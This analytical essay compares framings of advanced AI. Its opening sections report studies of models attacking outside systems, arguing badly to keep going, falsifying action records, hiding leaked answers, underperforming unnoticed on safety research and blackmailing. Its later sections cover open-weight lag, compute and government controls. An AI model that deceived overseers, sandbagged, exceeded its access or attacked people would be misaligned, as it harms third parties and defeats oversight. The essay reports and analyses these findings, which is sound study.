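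Järviniemi and colleagues describe Mythos 5's conduct as "motivated reasoning". When they asked whether the maintainer was real, the model often gave bad arguments that he was not. For example, it treated a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was himself an AI, although human programmers use such assistants every day. The researchers identified 15 kinds of clearly invalid argument, and every one favoured the conclusion that let the attack continue, so honest confusion explains little of the model's behaviour. They think the motive was probably to finish the task, but they had no access to the details of the model's training and call their evidence for this indirect.

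Severe cases still seem to be rare. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from the company's tests, training and other internal work. The search found four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems, and no others as severe. In all four, the test set-up had wrongly told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access. Forkast reports that Anthropic at first called its July cases closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The search began by looking for signs of internet access, so it would have missed other kinds of misconduct.

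### Concealment

The best evidence of concealment also comes from these cases. At least 20% of the agents that Wijk and colleagues studied showed clear interest in tampering with the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained small falsifications. When the agents gave a reason, it was always to deceive the automated scorer. They did not mention deceiving people, and they did not try to disguise their written reasoning, which the investigators could read.

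*Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of Anthropic's tests, gives a subtler example from an early version of the company's Mythos Preview. The model accidentally saw answers it was not supposed to use. It submitted one but widened its stated margin of error so that the result would not look suspiciously exact. Researchers who inspected the model's internal activity found patterns associated with avoiding suspicion, which is stronger evidence than the model's words alone. Anthropic did not see this behaviour in the final version. It was "fairly confident" that the model had been trying to complete its task by unwanted means and had no hidden goal.

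Kovacs (2026), in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra underperformed on safety research without disclosing it, and that OpenAI's monitors mostly missed this. Too much eagerness to finish the work does not easily explain the underperformance, because an overeager model would not do the work badly. The model might have had an aim that conflicted with the research. But the tasks included red-teaming, which means attacking a system to find its weaknesses, so the model may instead have been applying a learned reluctance to help with attacks. That explanation would fail if the model held back equally on safety research that involved nothing like an attack.

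### The trend across models

If such conduct increases with capability, newer models should do it more often. Järviniemi and colleagues tested this with 100 simulated hacking challenges in which a model could attack people outside the exercise. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to those people.

| Anthropic model | Attempted attacks | OpenAI model | Attempted attacks |
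|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| Mythos 5 | 60% | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | | |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | | |

OpenAI's models fit the prediction. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had already reported the increase in September, based on tests from before the model's public release. Constantin's *GPT-6 Astra ran supply-chain attacks in 29.2% of UK AISI simulations* (2026) gives a slightly lower rate from those tests. Anthropic's models fit the prediction only up to Mythos 5, after which their rate fell sharply.

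Anthropic's own tests show the same fall. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Help Net Security, November 2026) describes an experiment in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment for running a model safely. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. Misconduct therefore does not rise steadily with capability, which on its face favours the normal-technology framing.

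However, the newer models also suspect tests more often. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in 2% of its runs in the AISI simulations. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of cases in a different AISI test. AISI and Anthropic disagree over whether better training or awareness of tests explains the improvement, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

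A rough calculation shows how much suspicion could explain. Assume that Mythos 5.2 is no better behaved than Mythos 5, except that it never misbehaves when it suspects a test. Its rate would then be:

39% × share of scenarios without suspicion

For suspicion alone to bring this down to 3.1%, the model would have to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios. The 96% figure comes from a different test, but it is high enough to account for the whole fall. In the AISI simulations, a fall from 60% to Mythos 5.1's 0.3% would require suspicion in 99.5% of runs. Better training probably explains part of that fall, unless the model had suspicions it did not write down.

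Older evidence suggests that models act differently when they suspect they are being tested. In the blackmail experiment, Opus 4 blackmailed the manager in 55% of runs where it wrote that the situation was real and in 6.5% of runs where it wrote that it was in a test. The researchers grouped the runs by what the model wrote rather than assigning them at random, so other differences between the runs may have contributed.

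The OpenAI trend has the opposite weakness. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that the results it was seeing were fabricated. The apparent absence of real victims may have been part of why it attacked, in which case the 32% overstates how often it would do so in real use. AISI still recommends treating such conduct as important evidence, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing him as simulated.

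When Opus 5 and the later Anthropic models held back, they mostly wrote that an attack would be harmful or outside the task, whereas Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly cited practical obstacles. GPT-5.5's score of 0% may therefore reflect a lack of skill, and a more capable model with the same disposition could do worse.

### The comparison with ape-language research

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues, many of them at AISI, compared this research to 1970s attempts to teach apes sign language. Several teams reported that apes could converse. Then the psychologist Herbert Terrace reviewed recordings of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and found that many of its signs imitated or responded to what its teachers had just signed. Summerfield and colleagues see the same faults in work on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of aims that conflict with people's. They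 object that researchers rely on striking anecdotes, describe models in terms made for human minds, and lack a theory of what would count as scheming.

The blackmail experiment is easy to criticize. An inbox that contains a threat, a secret and little else steers a model much as a teacher's signing prompted the chimpanzee Nim. Lynch and colleagues conceded in their paper that their scenarios were artificial, that putting so many important details side by side might have prompted models to use them, and that they knew of no such case in real use. They defended the work as a way to find failures before they happen. They could also point out that Opus 4 blackmailed more often when it took the scenario to be real, whereas one would expect the opposite if it had merely been playing along.

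The 2026 work is less open to the criticism that the evidence is anecdotal. AISI ran eight models through 100 scenarios, and in the replays it changed one body of evidence while keeping the rest of the situation the same. The July incidents also weaken the complaint that the set-ups were leading, because those tests were meant to measure hacking skill, and their designers did not expect deception.

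The objection to human terms still has merit, because "motivated reasoning" describes a pattern in the model's arguments but can suggest that the model has a mind and is hiding something. Järviniemi and colleagues acknowledge that they rely heavily on what models write about themselves, which they cannot verify. UK AISI calls tests for misalignment "still nascent" and considers them much harder than tests of ability, since they must establish what a model will do when it has the chance.

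### Aims of its own, imitation or over-eagerness

The same misconduct may occur because a model has acquired an aim nobody gave it, is imitating characters from its training text, or is pursuing its assigned task without enough regard for limits. These explanations predict different results when researchers change the situation.

| Change | An aim of its own | Imitation of human text | Over-eager pursuit of the task |
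|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers make the task easy to complete honestly | Misconduct continues if it serves the aim | Little change if the story stays the same | Misconduct largely stops |
| They remove details that recall stories of rogue AI | Little change | Misconduct falls | Little change |
| They give the model many unrelated tasks | It works towards the same end in all of them | Its conduct varies with the role | Its ends change with the task |
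| They make misconduct lower the score on the task | It may misbehave anyway | It may misbehave anyway | Misconduct stops |

Over-eagerness explains most of the record. The trouble at Hugging Face clustered around tasks that the models could not solve, clearer instructions removed resistance to shutdown, and Mythos 5's bad arguments all allowed it to keep working. OpenAI adds that its training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which is a known cause of over-eagerness. Imitation probably helps explain why talk of survival affects how models respond to shutdown, and perhaps why the agents habitually called themselves a "swarm". Over-eagerness doesn't easily explain why some agents ruined their own runs to help others, unless they had adopted the group's goal as their task.

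None of these cases shows a model pursuing the same private goal across unrelated tasks, so the claim that today's systems have alien aims of their own has little support. Instrumental convergence rests on a weaker claim, which requires only that an agent have some goal, even an assigned one, and the record supports it much better. Agents deceived people and collected credentials to finish their work, though nobody had told them to do either. Suppose, for illustration, that someone who held the new-species framing had given such incidents a 60% chance of occurring by the end of 2026, and someone who held the normal-technology framing had given them 20%. The likelihood ratio would be 3 to 1 in favour of the new-species framing. It cannot be much higher, because Narayanan and Kapoor already accepted in 2025 that models sometimes deceive.

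A simple experiment would further distinguish the explanations. Researchers could let agents complete a task, confirm to them that they had passed, and leave them running with the same access. Over-eager agents should stop there, while agents with aims of their own would have a reason to keep gathering credentials. The Hugging Face case came close to this experiment, because some agents kept attacking for days after they had found the right answer. But they wrongly believed that more would be needed to pass, so to them the task was still unfinished.

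## How quickly advanced AI has spread to new holders

AI has so far spread because people publish, imitate, sell and sometimes steal it, although models have copied themselves in tests when researchers asked them to. The analogies differ in how fast they imply AI will spread. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares AI to a nuclear weapon and relies on states being able to guard advanced chips, which implies slow spread. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that governments cannot confine powerful AI to a few holders. Ding's theory of general-purpose technologies implies that AI will cross borders easily. Yudkowsky and Soares, who see AI as a new species, predicted that a superintelligence would copy itself.

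None of them gave a timetable. The closest is Anthropic's forecast that others would match Mythos within six to 18 months.

### The nuclear baseline

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in 1945. The Soviet Union followed in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, including India, Pakistan, North Korea and Israel, which has never confirmed its arsenal. Nuclear weapons have spread more slowly than President Kennedy feared in 1963, when he thought there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975.

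Secrecy explains little of the delay. Soviet spies obtained the American design, and the first Soviet bomb, tested in 1949, was largely a copy of it. Enriched uranium and plutonium were much harder to get than ideas, and treaties and political pressure later discouraged many states that could have built bombs. The nuclear analogy therefore predicts slow proliferation of AI only if chips are as hard to get as those materials were.

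### How far behind open-weight models are

A simple measure of proliferation is how long open-weight models take to match the best proprietary ones. For each open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available proprietary model first scored as high to when the open model's weights were released. Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in January 2025. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November 2026. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December.

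An open model's lag behind the frontier is shortest on the day of its release, then grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. By 3 December Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind. If each new leading open model came out two months behind the frontier and led for four months, the lag would range from two to six months and average four. Epoch AI reports the same average since January 2026, using its own index of capability.

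The lag also depends on the skill. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the best open model was six to seven months behind on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index. *How far behind are open models?* analyzed 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on public tests, but eight to ten months on tests with private questions. Developers can tune a model to public questions, even by accident, so the longer estimate may be closer to the real lag.

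### Why points and months disagree

Stanford HAI measures the gap in points on the Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers from anonymous models. Its ratings resemble chess ratings, so the standard chess formula converts a gap into an expected share of votes.

| Date | Lead of the best closed model over the best open one | Expected share of votes for the closed model |
|---|---|---|
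| May 2023 | 174 points | 73% |
| August 2024 | 7 points | 51% |
| March 2026 | 49 points | 57% |

By this measure, open models almost caught up with closed ones in 2024 and then fell further behind. By Raschka's measure, the leading open release of November 2026 was about as far behind as Llama 3.1 had been in 2024. The two measures are based on different tests, but their results could differ even on the same test, because the frontier does not advance at a constant rate. When closed models improve faster, an open model that trails by the same amount of time is further behind in ability.

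Time horizons make this easy to calculate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses METR's data to estimate that open models reach a given task length about 4.4 months after closed ones. The best closed model can therefore handle tasks longer by a factor of:

2^(lag / doubling time)

The lag gives a factor of 1.74 with Mozilla's doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models, and 2.3 with METR's current estimate of 3.6 months.

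Lags in months are also erratic because closed models improve in steps. GLM-5.1, from the Chinese company Z.ai, scored 149.9 on Epoch AI's index in April 2026, a level that GPT-5 had reached eight months earlier. Thirteen days later, Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6, which put it ahead of GPT-5 and five months behind Gemini 3 Pro. A difference of 1.7 points, much smaller than the uncertainty in either score, shortened the lag by three months.

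### How many developers are near the frontier

In early 2023 OpenAI led Google by 205 Arena points. Stanford HAI reports that by March 2026 four developers (Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI) were within 25 points of one another. At least six were within 50 points, including the Chinese developers Z.ai and ByteDance, and at least eight were within 80, including Alibaba and DeepSeek.

Companies can rejoin this group quickly. Meta was 168 points behind the leader in March, but in April it released Muse Spark, which scored about one point below GPT-5.4 on Epoch AI's index.

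Frontier AI is concentrated in fewer countries than nuclear weapons are. All eight frontier developers are American or Chinese, and France's Mistral was 87 points behind the leader. This comparison makes the nuclear analogy look slightly better than it should, because a 1945-type bomb is still a nuclear weapon, while a model that led the field in 2023 no longer counts as frontier AI. Many more countries could build a model like that today.

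### What a fixed capability costs

The price of using AI at a given level of capability has fallen sharply. Stanford's 2025 AI Index reports that the price of using a model that matched GPT-3.5 on a standard test of knowledge fell from $20 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) in November 2022 to $0.07 in October 2024, a more than 280-fold drop.

Training a competitive model also takes less computing power than it did. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released six months after GPT-5, took about one eleventh as much computing power to train and scored less than two points lower. It also scored slightly higher than Grok 4, which took more than 80 times as much. Epoch AI labels its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 speculative, but even if they were off by a factor of several, Kimi K2.5 would still have taken much less.

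Open models also push prices down, because any company with suitable hardware can offer them. The newsletter Interconnects describes "incredible cost-reductions" once a freely licensed model can do a task. Customers still pay more for the new tasks that the best closed models keep making possible.

### How capabilities spread

Followers spend less partly because they can build on the many methods that leading developers have published. DeepSeek, for example, described how it trained R1 to reason. The model produces a group of answers to each problem, fixed rules score them, and training reinforces those that beat the group's average. Developers who copy the method don't need a second model to judge the answers. In nuclear research, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to prevent such sharing by urging colleagues, in the years before the bomb, to keep their work on fission secret. According to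 a study that Hatz reviews, his success was limited at best.

A developer can also train a model on a stronger model's outputs, which is called *distillation*. University researchers built Vicuna-13B, the best open model on the Arena in May 2023, by training Meta's LLaMA on about 70,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared online. Distillation needs a stronger model to learn from, so it helps followers catch up with the leader but does little to help them overtake it.

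When a developer releases a model's weights openly, others can use the model without having to imitate it, and they can also build on it. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes K3.1 Pro as the company's earlier Kimi K3 with much more training. Because K3's weights were public, anyone with enough chips could have trained them further in the same way.

Researchers take knowledge with them when they change jobs. Former staff of Meta and Google DeepMind founded Mistral in 2023 and released its first model that September. Anthropic led the Arena five years after its founders left OpenAI.

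Theft can be faster still, since a model's weights are only a large file. Meta meant LLaMA for approved researchers, but someone put the weights online within about a week. Smugglers also move the hardware. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that by the end of 2025 they had brought chips equivalent to 660,000 Nvidia H100s into China, about a third of the country's computing power. The estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

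### The gap in computing power

Computing power has spread much less than AI models have, because a stolen model can be copied without limit, while a smuggled chip adds only one chip. Epoch AI estimates that since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the global total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, so ownership became more concentrated while capabilities spread.

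Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest AI sites, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) counted the cooling units visible in satellite images to work out how much power the buildings could use, and estimated from Huawei's sales which chips were inside. They put the site's capacity at the equivalent of 81,000 H100s, with a range of 36,000 to 141,000. That range is 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, if their figure for Colossus 2 is right. Epoch AI expects Horinger to reach the equivalent of only 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

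China's total AI compute is also low, which matters because a comparison of single sites would miss chips spread over many small ones. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* gives two estimates of the total, 2.7 and 2.8 million H100 equivalents. Colossus 2 alone has about two fifths as much.

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. At that rate, the sevenfold American lead over China in computing power equals roughly 20 months of growth. The best Chinese open model was about three months behind the frontier in December 2026, so Chinese developers trail by much less in models than in computing power.

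RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that China would match American models that year, while the United States kept its advantage in total computing power. The United States did keep that advantage, and China nearly matched its models, with the best Chinese model 39 Arena points behind in March 2026.

### Using a capability and producing the next one

Running a model takes far less hardware than training it. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about three trillion parameters. Stored at half a byte each, they take up 1.5 terabytes, which fits in the memory of 19 H100s. That is more hardware than a home computer has, but many companies and some criminals could rent it.

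A developer at the frontier needs thousands of times as many chips. Training GPT-4 took about 25,000 of them, and CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* cites experts who think the most advanced systems could need millions by 2030. The cost of building next year's model is rising even as the cost of matching last year's falls. The leader also pays for failed experiments, which a follower can skip.

China's experience with its own chips partly fits this difference. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported in 2025 that using Huawei chips had delayed the training of DeepSeek's next model, and that Western hardware still handled most of the company's output. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that by October 2025 Chinese chips had started to run popular models and developers were beginning to train on them. The delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter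 model on 50,000 Chinese chips, a claim that Tech Buzz China examines in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims*. But Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because it lacks advanced memory.

The nuclear framing is therefore wrong about access to capabilities that are a few months old, but it has so far been right that few can produce the newest ones. Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction of wide access has held up well, though it would also have been consistent with a lag of three years.

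The next two years should be more informative. If scarce chips hold back AI developers as scarce uranium held back nuclear weapons programs, open models should fall further behind the best closed ones as training runs grow. Suppose someone gives the best open model a 0.8 probability of still being less than six months behind at the end of 2027 under the normal-technology framing, and 0.4 under the nuclear one. That outcome would then favor the normal-technology framing by a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. A longer lag would be harder to interpret, because it could also result from Chinese companies no longer publishing their best weights.

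### Kimi K3.1 Pro and selective limits

A developer can leave some skills out of a model it releases openly. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Moonshot removed cyber-related material from the text and practice environments used to train Kimi K3.1 Pro, but kept general coding skills. The company wanted to avoid releasing weights that would push the limits of AI hacking. It made the cuts before release because it could not recall the weights afterwards.

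In a test by the US standards agency NIST, Kimi K3 had already completed an entire attack on a simulated company network in one of ten attempts. The attack takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. The network had no active defenders.

Moonshot tested how well the new model could find and exploit software flaws, compared with a version trained without the cuts. The figures come from Constantin (2026), *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*.

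| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

Moonshot's cuts raised the failure rate from 9.5% to 19% but removed only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. Much of the hacking skill evidently comes from being good at programming, which Moonshot wanted to keep. Other people can also train the public weights on hacking material, which may restore some of what the company removed.

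DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash limits the benefit further. It is also open and scored higher on the same test, so an attacker who finds Kimi K3.1 Pro too weak can download it instead. Guarding uranium worked because nearly every supplier eventually cooperated, and limits on open models would need similar cooperation from every developer near the frontier.

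## Whether governments treated frontier AI like nuclear technology, 2020 to 2026

Controls on uranium worked because governments imposed them, and any lasting limit on frontier AI would also need governments. People who compare AI to a nuclear weapon expect states to direct or closely guard the leading projects, and people who compare it to a hazard under inspection expect an international authority to supervise those projects. The record of what states did tests those expectations, but it is a weaker test of the nuclear analogy itself, because governments can misjudge a technology.

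### The nuclear checklist

US President Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act on 1 August 1946, almost a year after Hiroshima. The act gave a new civilian commission ownership of all fissionable material in the country and nearly all the plants that produced it. Information about making weapons or fissionable material became secret as soon as it existed, even if a private scientist had worked it out alone. People with access to it needed a background check. Companies could not own reactors until a 1954 law allowed the commission to license them.

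International controls took longer. The IAEA, founded in 1957, checks that states are not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature in 1968, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and obliges its other members to accept the agency's inspections.

This history includes seven controls to look for in the AI record: state ownership, secrecy by law, licensing, control of materials, inspection, treaty limits and staff vetting. Each scores "full" if governments have a binding rule of similar reach for frontier AI, "partial" if their measures are voluntary or much narrower, and "none" if there are only proposals or lapsed measures.

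### Chips, thresholds and institutes

The record effectively begins in October 2022, when the United States restricted exports to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia responded by designing slightly weaker chips for Chinese customers, and in October 2023 the government tightened the rules to cover those too. In January 2025 the Biden administration went much further with its "AI diffusion" rule, which sorted countries into three groups with different access to chips. It would also have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced proprietary models.

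The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind that rule, before companies had to comply with it. It blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, allowed them again that summer in return for 15% of the revenue, and in December said Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25%. A government that regarded these chips as it regards weapons-grade uranium would not let a company sell them to its main rival in return for a share of the revenue.

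President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to notify the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and to share the results of their safety tests. They didn't need permission to train or release the model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 (Linklaters, *New U.S. AI Executive Order favors tech innovation while prioritizing security*).

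The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets a lower threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Above it, the law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk", and the developer has to test the model, reduce the risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with 405 billion parameters and about 15.6 trillion tokens, therefore needed:

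6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations

That is almost four times the European threshold but well under half the American one.

Computing-power thresholds for AI borrow from nuclear safeguards, in which the IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb. That figure has hardly changed in decades, whereas the computing power needed for a given level of AI capability keeps falling. A threshold set just below the computing power used for GPT-5 would have missed Kimi K2.5, which by Epoch AI's estimate nearly matched GPT-5 with far less.

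Britain and the United States founded AI safety institutes around the time of the first international AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The institutes test models before release, but only with the developer's agreement. The American institute is now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ferguson puts its budget at $10 million, less than a senior researcher at a top AI company earns. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to let CAISI evaluate early versions of their models, according to GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House*.

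The summits moved away from anything like an IAEA for AI. The 28 signatories at Bletchley concentrated on safety, while the February 2026 New Delhi declaration stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", according to MeriTalk. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents the rejection of global governance as part of the American message there. Later that year, all G20 members, including China and Russia, endorsed non-binding principles that advise against creating new regulatory agencies for AI.

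China comes closer to licensing. Since August 2023, companies offering the Chinese public generative AI services that could influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The main purpose is to control the content that chatbots produce. The rules exempt research and products not offered to the public in China, and they have not stopped Chinese developers from publishing the weights of their best models for anyone to download.

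### The restrictions on Mythos

Until 2026 the US government had never stopped an American company from offering a frontier model. In April of that year, Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model on its own initiative because of the model's hacking ability. At the end of the month, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House opposed the company's plan to widen access, and an unnamed official confirmed this to Bloomberg. The plan would reportedly have given 120 companies access (The Star, *White House against Anthropic expanding Mythos model access*, 2026), about 70 of them for the first time (The Next Web, *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*).

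The reported reasons were security and a fear that Anthropic lacked the computing power to serve so many users. The company told Axios that computing power was "not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional users with the government (*Washington has a new Anthropic problem*, 2026). These reports describe pressure on a company but mention no legal order.

On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that introduced nuclear-style secrecy but no licensing. It told agencies to create classified tests of models' hacking abilities and the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers may give the government access to these models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. Earlier drafts had set 90 days, according to Washington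 Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026). The arrangement is voluntary, and the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence for developing or releasing them.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department required a licence anyway, under a different law. Its letter of 12 June barred Anthropic from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the only way to be sure of complying was to switch off both models for every customer. *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed to Bloomberg that Commerce had sent the letter, so the evidence for this episode is much firmer than for the one in April.

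The legal tool came from weapons control. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) explains that a 2018 law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may help someone develop weapons of mass destruction. The department had often used these letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says it is unprecedented to apply them to AI models and to access to those models.

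Anthropic understood the government's concern to be a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and other public models could do the same. The government has published neither the letter nor its reasons, so outsiders cannot check this account. If the account is accurate, the order restricted a capability that was already widely available, unlike controls on plutonium, which is hard to obtain.

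The government soon eased the restrictions. *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026), a Reuters story in the South China Morning Post, reports that on 26 June the government let more than 100 "trusted" American organisations use Mythos 5, and OpenAI said it was delaying the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Commerce withdrew the licence requirement on 30 June, 18 days after imposing it. DW reports that Anthropic had first agreed to look for and fix security problems and cooperate with the government.

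For those 18 days the United States came closer to nuclear-style control of a frontier model than any government had before. It decided who could use the model and excluded people by nationality, through a letter it did not publish. But the controls were brief, applied to only one company and did not restrict its research.

### The Accord and the talks in Geneva

The administration went back to voluntary methods. On 29 September President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI, with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page text that calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and it mentions future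 laws only vaguely.

The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists what each company agreed to do.

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an outside auditor |
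| 31 December 2026 | Announce a timetable for technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, and the companies hire them. An IAEA inspector, by contrast, works for an agency that the inspected state does not control. The task force does have a connection to national security, since its chair, Jay Clayton, is the director of national intelligence.

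The government has also kept its plan for reviewing frontier models confidential. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) urged the president to publish it. The secrecy of 1946 covered the physics and engineering of the bomb, whereas this secrecy covers the government's own procedures, and companies may still publish how their models work.

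The nearest thing to a treaty concerns autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing rules for them. Experts have two years to draft a text. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026) reports that governments left open whether the rules will be binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. Even a strict treaty would limit only what armies may deploy, so companies could still train any model they liked.

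### What people asked for

Proposals went much further than any of these acts. Dario Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) outlined legislation that would put evaluators inside AI companies and let the government block risky training. Companies would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build its successor. This would be real licensing, and Amodei's own company would need a licence. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the proposal "regulatory capture", meaning that the rules would serve the companies they are supposed to restrain.

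By contrast, the administration's own legislative proposal of March 2026 asked Congress not to create any new federal body to regulate AI, as Ferguson reports, and to stop states from regulating AI development.

The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission formally recommended that Congress establish a Manhattan Project for AI, but Congress has not done so. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) cites the recommendation and discusses how to set up such a project securely.

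### The score

| Control | Closest measure in force in December 2026 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| State ownership | Companies own the leading models | None |
| Secrecy by law | Classified US tests of hacking ability | Partial |
| Licensing | China's assessments of public AI services | Partial |
| Control of materials | US export controls on chips | Partial |
| Inspection | Tests by national institutes, with developers' consent; EU powers to examine models | Partial |
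| Treaty limits | Talks on autonomous weapons, with no text yet | None |
| Vetting of staff | The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees has lapsed | None |

No control scores "full", four score "partial" and three score "none". The partial scores are generous. Classified tests are a very small part of what the Atomic Energy Act kept secret, so a stricter scorer could reasonably mark secrecy as "none". The case for a higher score is strongest for chip controls, because they are binding and have lasted four years, but they apply only to exports. American companies can buy as many chips as they can afford, whereas in 1946 they could not own fissionable material.

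The record since 2020 counts against the expectations that states would direct the leading projects and that governments would create an international inspectorate, which they were further from doing in 2026 than in 2023. The comparison with the nuclear power industry is only slightly more accurate. It implies that national regulators would license operators, but in the United States nobody needs a licence to train or run a frontier model.

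### The predicted government project

In *IV. The Project*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner gave this part of the nuclear framing a date, predicting "some form of government AGI project" in the United States by 2027 or 2028. His prediction didn't require nationalisation. AI companies might work with the Pentagon as Boeing does, or join the government in a venture that was private in name only. The chapter gives enough detail to check progress towards such a project.

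| What Aschenbrenner expected | Situation in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Frightening demonstrations, such as AI hacking critical systems on its own | Partly: OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without human direction |
| Debate in Washington about a Manhattan Project for AGI | Yes |
| The leading companies merge their efforts, more or less voluntarily | No |
| Congress provides trillions of dollars for chips and power | No |
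| A few hundred core researchers move to a secure site | No |
| Democracies form a coalition | No, and the United States rejects global governance of AI |

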